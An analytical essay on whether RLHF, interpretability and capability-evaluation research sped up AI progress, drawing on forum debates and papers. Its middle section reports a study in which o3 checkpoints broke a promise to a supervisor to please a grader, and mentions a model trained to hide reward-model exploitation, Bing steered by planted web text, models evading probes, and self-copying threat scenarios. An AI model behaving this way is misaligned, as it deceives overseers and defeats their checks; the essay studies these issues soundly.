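Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, replied to the post that ChatGPT alone was worth about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, because it had set off a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's value. He credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's success, since he saw little other difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He also doubted that anyone else would have done the same soon. He wrote that in the year and a half between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, the only other company focused on capabilities to build its own RLHF system was Anthropic, where many of the staff came from OpenAI. The gap was actually about two and a half years, which strengthens his argument.

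Christiano at first called the $10 billion figure unreasonable. In his view, ChatGPT succeeded because it was an assistant that anyone could easily use and the public had not noticed how much language models had improved. OpenAI had also replaced GPT-3 with a better model, GPT-3.5. He thought people would have noticed the progress eventually, probably when GPT-4 came out. He also objected, as he does elsewhere, that claims like this add up to too much. Someone in the discussion pointed out that independent effects partly cancel, so 100 causes that each move investment up or down by $10 billion produce a typical variation of only $100 billion (√100 × 10).

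The two came closer once they had an estimate of total AI investment. Habryka guessed that the total for 2023 was $200 billion to $500 billion, including internal spending by companies such as Google. He supposed that it could vary by about half from year to year, and that successful products explained half of that variation, or $50 billion to $125 billion. ChatGPT's $10 billion would be 8 to 20 percent of the amount explained by successful products. Another commenter thought the totals were too high, reasoning that if four big technology companies each invested $50 billion, each could hire about 55,000 people for AI alone, when they employed only 100,000 to 200,000 in all. A smaller total would make ChatGPT's share larger.

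An extra $10 billion is a 2 to 5 percent increase on $200 billion to $500 billion, and Christiano was happy to accept an increase of that size. He guessed that it would bring AGI one to two weeks closer, or less than a week if the extra money lasted for only one year. He gave no calculation, but his earlier guess that 10 percent more researchers would speed progress up by 3 percent leads to similar numbers if money works the same way. Spending 2 to 5 percent more would then speed progress up by 0.6 to 1.5 percent, which is 2 to 5 days over one year and 7 to 16 days over three.

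Habryka's own estimate was 8 to 16 weeks. He thought the money ChatGPT attracted was aimed more directly at AGI than most AI spending, and so sped up AGI three to five times as much per dollar. This alone raises one to two weeks to three to ten. He reached 8 to 16 weeks by also including a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies much fiercer, and because he expected the new investment to attract more. Christiano estimated the whole effect of releasing ChatGPT at one to four weeks.

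| Assumption | Christiano | Habryka |
|---|---|---|
| How much closer ChatGPT brought AGI | 1–4 weeks | 8–16 weeks |
| Effect of each extra dollar | Like other AI spending | 3–5 times other AI spending |
| RLHF's share of ChatGPT's success | Small | At least half |
| Would others soon have used RLHF? | Yes | Doubtful |

The disagreement about RLHF is therefore wider than the disagreement about ChatGPT. If RLHF accounts for half of Habryka's 8 to 16 weeks, then 4 to 8 weeks were lost to it. If it accounts for a tenth of Christiano's 1 to 4 weeks (a share chosen only for illustration), the loss was 1 to 3 days, close to the figure in his footnote.

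RLHF breaks even if it saved the safety field a few days, by Christiano's numbers, or a month or two, by Habryka's. So much later alignment work builds on RLHF that it could plausibly have saved two months, so even Habryka's estimate does not make it clearly net negative. But if somebody else would have done the same work six months later, safety researchers gained at most six extra months to use it.

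Habryka was also worried about who had joined the race and about the prospects for regulation, which an estimate measured in weeks does not capture. He considered Google and Microsoft less careful than the companies then leading in AGI, and expected regulation to be much harder with both committed to AI. Another commenter answered that large companies often welcome rules that burden their smaller rivals, and that sudden progress might turn the public in favour of regulation.

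### What RLHF added to the models

Much of the argument depends on how good a chatbot OpenAI could have built without RLHF. The best measurements come from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 about 85 percent of the time, and to GPT-3 with a carefully chosen prompt 71 percent of the time. About 73 percent of the time, they preferred it to a model of the same size that had only learned to imitate written answers. Reinforcement learning therefore made a difference that people noticed, so it is generous to say that imitation works "nearly as well."

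The more famous result, that a small InstructGPT beat a GPT-3 more than 100 times its size, is weaker evidence about RLHF because the small model had also learned by imitation. The comparison with the imitation-only model is not quite fair either, because RLHF used much more human work. The imitation-only model learned from about 13,000 prompts. The reward model learned from 33,000, and for each one a person ranked four to nine answers, which gave up to 36 comparisons. Imitation training might have done better with the same amount of human work.

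The test prompts probably favoured InstructGPT, since most came from people who were already using an earlier version of it. The effect seems to have been small, because the results were similar on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3. A bigger limitation is that the study measured which answers contractors preferred, not how many more people would use a product or invest in its maker.

RLHF also lowered the models' scores on several standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French, until OpenAI mixed ordinary text prediction back into the training. This fits Christiano's view that RLHF made the models more useful without making them much more capable.

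Two later OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, look like a natural experiment. According to commenters who cited OpenAI's documentation, the company trained 002 to imitate the model-written answers that reviewers had rated highest, and trained 003 with full RLHF. Christiano saw comparisons that suggested a real but modest improvement. One person who used the models most days noticed a large jump from the original GPT-3 to 002, and a much less obvious one from 002 to 003. Another found 002 unimpressive in conversation and, on the day ChatGPT came out, thought it was far better.

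The experiment has two faults that bias it in opposite directions. The older model already learned from human ratings, so comparing it with 003 leaves out much of what human feedback contributes. But OpenAI generally trained each model on the best data it had at the time, so 003 may have been better for reasons unrelated to RLHF. The large jump from GPT-3 to 002 is also hard to attribute to human feedback, because 002 started from the improved GPT-3.5.

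Microsoft then added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing, and the chatbot became notorious for aggressive answers. Habryka saw it as an example of a chatbot without RLHF and called it "economically unviable". He was relying on a guess by the writer Gwern that Microsoft had used only supervised training, meaning imitation of example conversations. A commenter who accepted the guess thought Microsoft had done the training badly, because Bing repeated itself in ways that text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA did not, though neither had full RLHF. Bing could also read web pages, and some users planted text online to steer it. Because the training method is unknown and web search may have influenced the answers, the episode provides very little evidence about RLHF.

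It did lead one commenter to suggest that RLHF might improve a typical answer only slightly but prevent many terrible ones. A company deciding whether to release a chatbot has good reason to care most about those. If this is right, the modest differences in preference scores understate RLHF's commercial value. Habryka offered to bet that if Microsoft tried to repair Bing with supervised training alone, Bing's errors would remain substantially more catastrophic than ChatGPT's.

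### The forecasts in hindsight

Habryka recalled, though he said he might be misremembering, that before ChatGPT Christiano had thought a commercial effect of this size unlikely. Christiano's reasoning, as Habryka remembered it, was that if RLHF removed a major obstacle to selling AI, more capabilities researchers would already have been working on it. That argument looks weak now, since ChatGPT, which was trained with RLHF, became the fastest-growing consumer application in history within about two months, by one widely reported estimate. Habryka responded by raising his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by 50 percent.

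Christiano also doubted that ChatGPT's reception had raised OpenAI's value by $10 billion. Investors have since valued the company at hundreds of billions of dollars, so he probably underestimated the effect. It is still unknown how much total AI investment ChatGPT caused. Spending rose steeply after its release, but GPT-4 and its rivals were coming anyway, and nobody can observe how much would have been invested in 2023 without ChatGPT.

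Christiano's claim that others would have used RLHF anyway has held up better. He pointed to John Schulman, whom the Dwarkesh Podcast also credits with leading the creation of ChatGPT. Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models after GPT-3, so Christiano expected that he would have developed RLHF or something equally good. Habryka replied that Schulman cared about safety and might have been talked out of it, and asked for examples from organisations with no connection to Christiano. The ten papers from before 2017 are partial examples, as are the groups that, according to the InstructGPT team, used human feedback for translation in 2018 and for dialogue in 2019. These examples make it likely that somebody would eventually have built a product using human feedback, but not that it would have happened by 2022.

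In a late 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Christiano called his work on RLHF "mostly a case of acceleration", because he had expected the method to arrive eventually anyway. He now thought the publicity around ChatGPT was probably net negative if one considers only its effect on the speed of AI development, but he was not sure, because it had also led governments to start preparing. He still believed that alignment work as a whole significantly reduces the risk of an AI takeover before it speeds AI up by as much as a year.

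He also argued that if faster AI were bad only because it left less time for alignment research, alignment research could never be net negative. That claim is too strong, because a single project can still fall short of the break-even point.

### Whether simpler methods took over

Companies expanded reinforcement learning after they had competent chatbots, although they could have dropped it if imitation worked nearly as well. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes the leading companies as scaling it up massively. Much of the new training uses automated graders, such as programs that test whether a model's code works, instead of human ratings.

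Simpler ways of using human ratings did appear, such as direct preference optimisation in 2023. It learns from the same kind of comparisons as RLHF but without a separate reward model or a reinforcement learning step, which shows that these parts of the 2017 method were not essential. It still depends on people comparing answers, however, so it doesn't show that imitation would have been enough.

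Christiano predicted in 2023 that RLHF would become more important with time, and reinforcement learning in general has. The growth of automated grading makes it harder to say how much his work contributed to this. Researchers were training game-playing systems on automatic scores before 2017, and someone would surely have tried the same on code. But Irving's team had to build much of the infrastructure for training language models with reinforcement learning, and others at OpenAI could then use it.

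### Whether it led to work on harder problems

The main benefit Christiano hoped for was slow to arrive. He had expected debate and similar methods to start giving interesting results with a mid-sized version of GPT-3, and he now thinks he underestimated the model size needed by a factor of about 100. Most of the follow-up work did not go well on GPT-3 and seemed to start working only on later models. He considers this the best argument that his work had little impact, because safety researchers could have waited for somebody else to develop RLHF and meanwhile studied methods that work on small models.

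RLHF gave researchers realistic failures to study, as he had predicted. Anthropic trained a model to exploit the systematic biases of RLHF reward models and hide that it was doing so, then had four human teams investigate it. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a public version in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* so that others could test their own methods of finding hidden objectives. The benefit is real but somewhat circular, since a reward model's biases need investigating only because companies train on reward models. The benefit is greater if the same methods can also find hidden objectives from other kinds of training.

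### Models that work for the grader

The robot that only appeared to grasp an object had learned behaviour that its evaluators rewarded by mistake. A more capable model might form an idea of what its grader rewards and pursue that regardless of what its developers intended. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, call this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model and an aligned one behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers intended.

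Their test changes what a model believes about its grader. They make two copies of the model and train each on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs and OpenAI's leaders want honesty. In the other's, the preferences are reversed. The researchers then measure how differently the two copies behave:

*Gap = rate of a behaviour when the grader wants it and the leaders don't − rate when the leaders want it and the grader doesn't*

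The gap should be negative for a model that tries to please its developers and positive for a reward-seeker. The researchers use training documents because a capable model that reads about a grader's preferences in its instructions may suspect it is being tested and change its behavior.

They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a long run of reinforcement learning without safety training. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but can finish its work only by breaking the promise. The late version broke it 87 percent of the time if it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9 percent of the time if it believed the grader rewarded honesty. The early version's rates were 40 and 24 percent. Before reading any documents, the late version had broken the promise about as often as when it believed the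 grader rewarded finishing the task. Its honesty seems to have depended largely on whether it believed honesty would be rewarded.

The same trend appeared in trivial choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. For each of four versions of o3, the team trained 36 copies, covering three style choices, six pairs of authorities and both directions. Across 14 coding tests, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users, OpenAI's leaders and an invented EU law. When the conflict did not involve the grader, the model's behaviour changed comparatively little. The increase was clear on two of the team's four main tests and mixed on the other two.

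The measurement also gave sensible results for models whose habits were already known. When Redwood Research trained the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on its tasks for reward, the model's average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 points. For a second model, Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 to 15. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the study, notes that the smaller rise matches Redwood's impression that Kimi K2.5 had absorbed the cheating less deeply.

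The study tests RLHF only indirectly. The o3 run was meant to improve capabilities, the beliefs concerned an automated code grader, and the model had not received the safety training that OpenAI gives its products. Højmark and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning on outcomes is the main cause, and RLHF is only one form of it. A model trained on human ratings might instead learn to please people, or might behave this way only in conversation.

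Even so, the result supports the critics who said this kind of training can hide problems. A reward-seeking model may do very well on alignment tests because it recognises what they reward, and punishing its bad behaviour may teach it only where graders are looking. Christiano shared the underlying worry, writing in 2023 that he mostly cared about whether an AI selected for high reward might disempower people to get that reward. Later that year he said GPT-4 was about capable enough to show early signs of such behaviour with some help.

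Whether to count reward-seeking against RLHF research depends on what companies would have done without that research. If they would have relied on imitation for longer, the research made the problem appear sooner. If they would have gone straight to automated graders, models would probably have learned to seek reward anyway, and safety researchers would have had less experience of how training on rewards goes wrong. The expansion of automated grading makes this second possibility more likely for coding models. Companies would probably have relied on imitation for longer with chatbots, because a program can't easily score the quality of their answers.

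## The dispute over interpretability research

RLHF changes how a model behaves, so people can compare models trained with and without it. Interpretability research mostly produces knowledge, and its effect on risk depends on who uses that knowledge and for what. In April 2023, Hobbhahn and Chan asked whether researchers should publish interpretability findings. They found no general answer and advised researchers to weigh how much each finding helps alignment against how much it could advance capabilities.

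### From understanding a model to improving it

Hobbhahn and Chan described three routes by which interpretability could make AI more capable:

- A researcher might find an improvement directly, for instance by redesigning a network to make it easier to understand and discovering that it also works better. Hobbhahn and Chan knew of no such case.
- A finding might inspire somebody else's design. They knew of two papers whose authors confirmed that interpretability work had been a core motivation.
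- Better tools might speed up debugging. A developer who could check whether a network had learned a particular concept could adjust the training and try again much sooner.

They expected that most findings would change nothing but a few might matter a great deal. A researcher who had published five minor results without harm had therefore learned little about whether a major one would be safe. A deep insight into how networks store information carried the most risk, while a description of one more circuit (a group of network parts that together perform some task) carried very little.

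Publication could also raise risk without making models more capable. If researchers publish their best methods for detecting deception, developers may train models until they pass those tests, and the models may still deceive people in ways the tests don't detect. Hobbhahn and Chan wanted researchers to keep some tests in reserve for this reason.

The case for publishing was that alignment is probably hard and needs many people who can build on each other's work. Open papers also attract newcomers, criticism and academic respect. Hobbhahn and Chan therefore suggested choosing the size of the audience, and listed four levels of publication from smallest to largest:

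1. a private document for a few trusted people
2. a post on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, where many readers care about alignment
3. a paper on a public preprint server
4. a paper at a major conference

A finding that might advance AI capabilities a lot should start as a private document, while a harmless one can go straight to a conference. The choice of venue doesn't fully control how far a finding spreads, since a popular Twitter thread can bring a forum post to many more readers than its writer planned.

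Several of the people whose opinions they collected thought interpretability had done little for capabilities so far, but drew different conclusions. The AI researcher Richard Ngo wanted to publish almost everything, because he had much bigger worries. Stephen Casper, who studies interpretability, pointed out that many methods that make networks easier to understand also make them perform worse, which is a good reason to publish those methods. Like Nanda, he thought that work too risky to publish was often not worth doing.

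Nanda suggested asking whether a result would directly help a capabilities researcher without teaching anyone much about how models work. He thought tracing more remote effects was hopeless. He also thought newcomers worried far too much, since a first project without a mentor was unlikely to produce good research, let alone a dangerous breakthrough.

Another contributor worried more about what would happen if interpretability research succeeded. This person guessed that to catch a deceptive model, researchers might need to understand language models well enough to write one as good as GPT-2 by hand, with no training. People who could do that could probably also build much better models, because current designs came largely from trial and error and nobody had reason to think they were close to the limit. Nanda also expected successful interpretability to advance both safety and capabilities,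 but thought it would still do far more good on balance than most capabilities work.

### What induction heads do

Both papers Hobbhahn and Chan had in mind drew on a finding from Anthropic's *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). Most language models are transformers, which use attention to compare each word with every earlier word. Each layer contains several attention "heads" that respond to different things. Some of them, called induction heads, continue a pattern from earlier in the text. If a text mentions "Ada Quill" and later says "Ada", an induction head makes the model more likely to write "Quill".

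This requires two heads in different layers. The earlier head passes each word some information about the word before it, so "Quill" now carries a sign that it followed "Ada". When the model reaches the second "Ada", the induction head finds the word with that sign, "Quill", and copies it.

Anthropic found that these heads form at the point in training when models suddenly get much better at learning from the text they are given. It proposed that the heads account for most of this ability in large models, though it called its evidence "preliminary and indirect". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, reports that disabling the heads in experiments confirms their role in small models made only of attention layers, but in larger models the mechanism is more complicated.

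### How the finding entered a new design

Attention takes a lot of computation for long texts, because doubling the length roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. State space models process a text in order and keep a running summary of fixed size, so their computation grows roughly in proportion to the length. In 2022, however, they were clearly worse at language than models that used attention.

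Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, used the induction-heads work to find out why. They tested small models on two tasks. In one, the model had to recall which symbol had followed a special marker earlier in the sequence. In the other, associative recall, it read pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3" and had to give the number paired with a particular letter. Existing state space models did badly, and Fu and colleagues concluded that they lacked the ability to remember what came just after some event and to compare symbols in different places.

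They designed a new layer, H3, to supply both. It computes three signals from each word, Q, K and V, and combines them like this:

*Output = Q × long memory (short memory (K) × V)*

Suppose the text contains "a 3" and later "a" again. When the layer reads "3", the short memory still holds the "a" before it, and multiplying by V stores the "3" in the long memory, where it stays for the rest of the text. Multiplying by Q then releases the "3" only when the current symbol is "a". The short memory does much the same job as the earlier of the two heads in a transformer, which adds information to each word about what came before it.

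The table shows how well two-layer models did on the exercises and how well larger models of the same types predicted ordinary web text. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word, so lower is better.

| Model | Recall after a marker | Associative recall | Perplexity without attention | Perplexity with two attention layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S4D | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 | not reported |
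| Gated State Spaces | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 100% | 99.8% | 21.0 | 19.6 |

A transformer with attention in every layer had a perplexity of 20.6. H3 therefore closed most of the gap without using attention, which is good evidence that the interpretability finding had pointed to a real weakness. But adding two ordinary attention layers helped the older Gated State Spaces model even more. With those layers in place, H3's advantage over it shrank from 3.0 points to 0.2. This matters because most of the successful successors also keep some attention.

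*Hyena Hierarchy* (Poli, Massaroli and colleagues, 2023) generalised H3 by allowing any number of rounds of memory and multiplication. It also extended H3's exercises, which it described as grounded in work on mechanistic interpretability, to longer sequences and larger vocabularies. At about 350 million parameters, Hyena matched a transformer's perplexity with roughly 20 percent less computing.

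The exercises were too easy. *Zoology* (Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2023) trained 17 models and found that transformers still outperformed H3, Hyena and similar designs. On average, 82 percent of the gap came from transformers being better at recalling phrases that had appeared earlier in the text. A transformer with 70 million parameters did this better than a Hyena with 1.4 billion, even though such designs had scored perfectly on the recall exercise. That exercise asked one question per text and used fewer than 50 symbols, while real writing requires many recalls with a huge vocabulary. Designers who had relied on the borrowed exercise had therefore solved only part of the problem.

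### The forecast of 2023

In 2023, *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* expected H3 and Hyena to have little effect on how soon advanced AI arrives, and judged it unlikely that this type of architecture would become the state of the art. Chan went further in the discussion below it, writing that other researchers had credited interpretability for improvements before, but that as far as he knew none of those improvements had survived in the largest models.

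Later designs quickly moved away from H3, which applies the same memory rules to every word. In *Mamba*, Gu and Dao (2023) let each word determine how much the model remembers and forgets, which they called selection. The paper names the induction-heads task as one of two that motivated selection, and it cites Anthropic's work. Dao had also worked on H3, and *Mamba* bases the layout of its layers partly on H3. *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025), a survey, treats H3 as the last and most successful attempt to manage without selection.

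Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024), in *Gated Delta Networks*, then combined the forgetting mechanism from Mamba's successor with a much older idea, the delta rule, which dates from 1960. Their model keeps a memory *S* and files each new item *v* under a label *k*:

*S*(new) = *α* × *S*(old) × (*I* − *β* × *kkᵀ*) + *β* × *vkᵀ*

*α* sets how much of the whole memory is kept, and *β* sets how strongly a new item replaces the old entry under the same label. If the old entry is 10, the new item is 20, *α* is 1 and *β* is 0.5, the entry becomes 15. Setting *α* near zero erases the whole memory. When Yang and colleagues hid a number in a text of about 4,000 tokens (words or parts of words), the combined model found it 92 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent for Mamba2 and 19 percent for the delta rule alone. At 8,000 tokens, the combined model's success rate fell to 30 percent because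 a memory of fixed size can hold only so much.

Developers dealt with this limit by building hybrids, in which most layers use a fixed-size memory and the rest use attention. *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) refined the gated delta rule so that different parts of the memory could fade at different rates. Its hybrid outperformed an attention-only model given the same training. It used up to 75 percent less memory for stored text, and it generated answers up to six times as fast at a length of one million tokens. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) reports more efficient training than a comparable transformer, in one of the more carefully controlled large comparisons.

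By mid-2026 such hybrids had become very large. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a 550-billion-parameter model that combines Mamba layers with attention. The model was about as accurate as other leading open models and produced text 1.6 to 5.9 times as fast, though NVIDIA ran its own model and the rivals on different software. In July Kimi (2026) announced K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters. In the company's tests, K3 ranked behind only Claude Fable 5 and GPT 5.6 Sol. According to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, 69 of K3's 93 layers use the refined delta rule, and the November update, K3.1 Pro, kept all 69.

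Nobody builds leading models from H3 or Hyena, so the prediction about the state of the art was right about those two architectures. But it was wrong, or at least much too confident, about the broader family of architectures they belong to, which now makes up most of the layers in one of the best open models. The companies with the best models don't publish their designs, so outsiders can't tell whether those models are also hybrids.

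### How much credit the finding can bear

K3 is a descendant of H3, but it has many other ancestors. One component seems to have survived from H3 to K3. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) traces the "short convolution" in Mamba, which mixes each word with the few words before it, back to H3's short memory, and Kimi's diagram of K3 still includes convolutions of this kind. *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models* (2025) found that Mamba cannot do associative recall without this component, although Mamba retrieves the answer directly rather than using the two-step method of induction heads.

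But *Physics of Language Models* also points to a similar component in Primer, a transformer variant that Google researchers found by automated search in 2021, before Anthropic published its paper on induction heads. So somebody would probably have added short convolutions to these models anyway. Arora and colleagues trace research on associative recall to 1969, and H3's designers adapted their recall exercise from earlier machine-learning work. Forgetting mechanisms resemble those in recurrent networks from the 1990s, and H3 borrowed from linear attention, a form of attention that needs less computation and that other researchers had proposed in 2020.

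Hybrids also keep ordinary attention for the skill that the induction-heads work identified. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) found that when hybrids retrieve information, the remaining attention layers perform the lookup, while the layers that need less compute help determine what to look for. If H3 had fully solved recall, developers would have less reason to keep those attention layers.

The finding probably helped designers mainly by letting them learn early what their models were bad at and test improvements quickly, which may have saved them months. Whether this made the original research net negative depends on the size of the speed-up. Suppose hybrids have made AI progress 2 percent faster (an invented figure) for two years, which brings dangerous AI about 15 days closer. If the induction-heads work was worth ten researcher-years of safety progress, its threshold in a field of 1,000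 researchers is 3.7 days. It would then be net negative only if at least a quarter of the speed-up would not have happened without it. A quarter seems high, given how many other routes led to hybrids, but nobody can rule it out.

The prediction that H3 and Hyena would not shorten timelines much is therefore still plausible. The 2023 reasoning was weaker in assuming that an unimpressive first model meant an unimportant line of research. H3 came out only nine months after Anthropic's paper, but the approach took another three and a half years to reach a model of K3's size.

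### Soares's case for closing research that succeeds

Soares's argument would hold even if H3 did not matter. In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023), he praised interpretability as some of the best work that many people can do incrementally. He guessed that the field was not yet close to insights that would greatly improve capabilities, and that secrecy would slow its growth. But he expected that if interpretability became good enough to change humanity's prospects, it would produce serious capability gains before it made anyone safe, so he thought researchers would have to start working in private before that point.

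He wanted researchers to form a network across organisations, share results freely with each other, and promise not to use them to advance capabilities. He also thought it much more important to stop publishing research aimed directly at capabilities.

One commenter replied that Soares was picturing interpretability as a few big discoveries, when it might be more like software. Popular programming tools improve because thousands of users complain, fix small faults and add features, and a closed network would lose most of that. The commenter would accept capabilities being six months further ahead in five years if every developer could by then easily look inside a model. That trade is reasonable if developers would use the tools to find dangerous faults, but not if they would mostly use them to improve their products.

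Another commenter gave a reason to expect the risk to grow. Developers have mostly improved models by trying many changes and keeping those that work. This approach costs more as models become more expensive, so developers have more reason to look for ideas in interpretability research.

Soares's plan is difficult to follow in practice because it is hard to know when to stop publishing. The induction-heads paper described how existing models work and gave no instructions for building a better one. A researcher who followed Hobbhahn and Chan's advice might have treated it as risky because it was a basic insight, but that advice would apply to nearly every important finding in the field. One commenter on Hobbhahn and Chan's post accepted this and said that Anthropic's circuit research was excellent and had probably been harmful to publish. Nanda answered that the research had drawn many people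 into interpretability, which could be a huge benefit if their work succeeded.

### The possibility that it helps neither side

Casper suggested in 2023 that much mechanistic interpretability might not matter to engineers working on either safety or capabilities. In the discussion of the H3 case, he added that mechanistic interpretability had not yet done anything impressive and that other safety methods often did the same jobs better. If he was right, the worry about capabilities was misplaced, and the real drawback was that the research took up talented people's time that could have gone to more useful work.

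A more hostile commenter there agreed that interpretability had produced few lasting gains for anyone, but still thought it net negative. The commenter argued that capabilities research is easier and employs more people, so capabilities researchers will exploit any new understanding first. The commenter proposed studying only things that matter to alignment, such as how a model represents values. The main example was activation addition, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a chosen pattern to its internal activity.

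Another participant pointed out a gap in the argument. If capabilities research is easy because there are many ways to make progress, one more adds little, but a single good idea could help alignment a great deal if alignment is hard because nobody has found a way that works. A discovery might therefore help safety more than capabilities, even though more people use it for capabilities. Narrow research is also less likely to reveal problems that nobody thought to look for.

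Since then some leading teams have lowered their expectations. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which Nanda leads, reported disappointing results from tests of sparse autoencoders, a popular tool that splits a model's internal activity into separate features that people can label. The tool was worse at detecting unfamiliar kinds of harmful requests than a probe, a simple detector trained directly on the model's activity. The team moved most of its effort to other work. In December 2025 it announced a wider shift from reverse-engineering whole networks to using whatever methods helped with specific safety problems.

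Anthropic remained more ambitious. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in April 2025 that the company aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. But even enthusiasts now describe large gaps. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026), by its chief scientist, Thomas McGrath, says that common tools miss much of the structure inside networks and that the field is only beginning to understand circuits.

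These changes make it less likely that somebody will soon understand networks well enough to design far better ones. But they may make small capability gains more likely. A team that judges its methods by results on practical tasks is more likely to produce something useful, and a method that fixes a model's faults is often useful to the people selling the model. In 2023, Nanda had hoped that the field would value scientific understanding over making "a number go up".

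### Goodfire and training with interpretability tools

Goodfire wants to use interpretability to control what a model learns during training. Developers usually train a model, test it, change the data or the rewards and try again. McGrath compares this to steering a bus by looking in a fogged-up mirror. He wants to see what the model would learn from each example and keep only the intended lessons, a process he calls intentional design.

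His illustration is a text in which a model does basic mathematics while talking like a pirate. Ordinary training on such texts would make the model better at mathematics and also make it talk like a pirate. Goodfire's method has three steps:

1. Calculate how the example would change the model.
2. Use a sparse autoencoder to break this change into labelled parts, such as "mathematics" and "pirate speech".
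3. Apply the parts that somebody wants and leave out, or even reverse, the others.

A person could make the choice by writing "stop talking like a pirate". For alignment, a second language model with a written set of principles might check every example. Deleting the pirate part from each change does not work, because the data still reward pirate speech and the model learns to represent it another way. McGrath says other algorithms avoid this by not working against what training rewards, and cites several earlier methods as inspiration.

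Critics on LessWrong called this an instance of "the most forbidden technique", training a model against the tool used to inspect it. If a probe detects deceptive thoughts and training penalizes the model whenever the probe fires, the model may stop deceiving people, or it may learn to represent deception in a form that the probe misses. The second outcome is worse than doing nothing, because the model is still deceptive and the probe no longer detects it.

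One person wondered whether Goodfire escapes the problem by choosing among parts of a change instead of punishing thoughts. Another replied that this would work only if people could identify and correctly interpret every part, because otherwise the unwanted lesson would end up in the parts they didn't understand. A third critic defended the slow cycle of training and testing that McGrath wants to replace as one of the best assurances that nobody has trained a model's internal workings to look good.

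McGrath accepts that the simple version fails in this way. He responds with an experiment on hallucinations, which are false statements that a model makes up. A probe checks for signs of hallucination and rewards the model for avoiding them, but it reads the activity of a frozen copy of the model, which doesn't change during training. The model being trained can therefore affect the reward only through the text it writes, not by rearranging its internal activity. McGrath reports that hallucinations fell, that the method kept working through billions of tokens of training, and that the probe could still detect hallucinations in the trained model.

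This answers the simplest form of the objection, but the model could still learn to write false statements that the frozen copy does not recognise as false. Hallucination is also a fairly easy case, because people can check the model's claims against the facts. They can't easily check for a hidden goal, which is where they would most need a reliable probe.

McGrath proposes using one set of interpretability tools in training and a different set for the final inspection in such cases. Training tools have to use little compute, since they run on every example. Inspection happens once before release, so it can use slower methods, such as AI agents that investigate a model at length. This is close to Hobbhahn and Chan's advice to keep some tests in reserve. McGrath concedes that many tools rest on the same assumptions about how networks store information. A model that learned to evade one might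 therefore evade several. He calls all the proposed solutions hypothetical and says they would need extensive testing before anyone used them on a leading model.

Not every commenter opposed the general idea. One suggested that some ways of connecting a model's inner workings to its rewards might be safe, because human compassion seems to depend on a reward that responds to beliefs inside the brain, such as the belief that a distant friend is suffering, and it does not usually fade with age. But this commenter thought that finding such methods would require a theory nobody has yet, and that Goodfire's work was probably not heading towards it. People also disagreed about how central the plan was to the company's business. One commenter said that the customer work they had seen did not involve this kind of training, and McGrath confirmed that it was one research direction among several.

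Most of the argument was about whether the method would spoil safety tests. Its effect on capabilities received less attention, although McGrath expects intentional design to let models learn more from each example and much more from the same amount of computing. That would be an example of Hobbhahn and Chan's third route, on a larger scale than faster debugging alone. McGrath says Goodfire is not trying to build a general superintelligence or AI that improves itself, and wants to help alignment keep up with companies that are. But a training method that removes unwanted behaviors and needs less data would be valuable to those companies whether or not they cared about alignment.

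## The dispute over measuring what AI systems can do

Like interpretability research, a capability evaluation produces knowledge, so its effect on risk depends on who learns the result and how they respond.

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, runs the best-known evaluations of this kind. Its mission is to publish evidence about what advanced AI can do, what risks follow and how well safeguards work. Its co-founder Beth Barnes told the interviewer Filan, in *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes*, that the basic aim is to stop dangerous AI from taking the world by surprise.

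METR's evaluators start with a story of how AI might cause a catastrophe and work backwards. For example, a model might copy itself onto other computers and keep running without permission. To do this, it would have to find and pay for computing power, perhaps by dealing with criminals while a government tries to stop it. The evaluators turn such activities into tasks they can run safely and repeatedly, then look for shorter, cheaper tasks that predict success at the long ones. A developer can agree in advance to strengthen its safeguards if a model gets a certain result, and many AI companies have adopted such policies.

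A company can use the result of a test for dangerous capabilities to see where its model fails and train it to do better, and an investor can treat the same result as a reason to put more money into AI. This is hard to avoid because a good test of dangerous autonomy has to resemble long, difficult, real work, and AI companies want to sell models that can do that work.

### Christiano's case for publishing

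In 2023 METR was still ARC Evals, a project Christiano had helped start. It had tested GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude but published no transcripts and few details about the agents it built from them. Christiano argued that it should eventually share much more, including tasks, scores, models' strengths and weaknesses, and even small improvements in agent design if these were hard to separate from the results.

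Christiano's main reason was that people who underestimate AI take too few precautions. A company may not bother to protect a model from theft, or may wrongly assume that the model can't tell a test from real use. Governments respond mostly to dangerous abilities, so they respond late if they don't know those abilities exist. Christiano thought that realistic improvements in understanding could cut the risk from AI by tens of percent.

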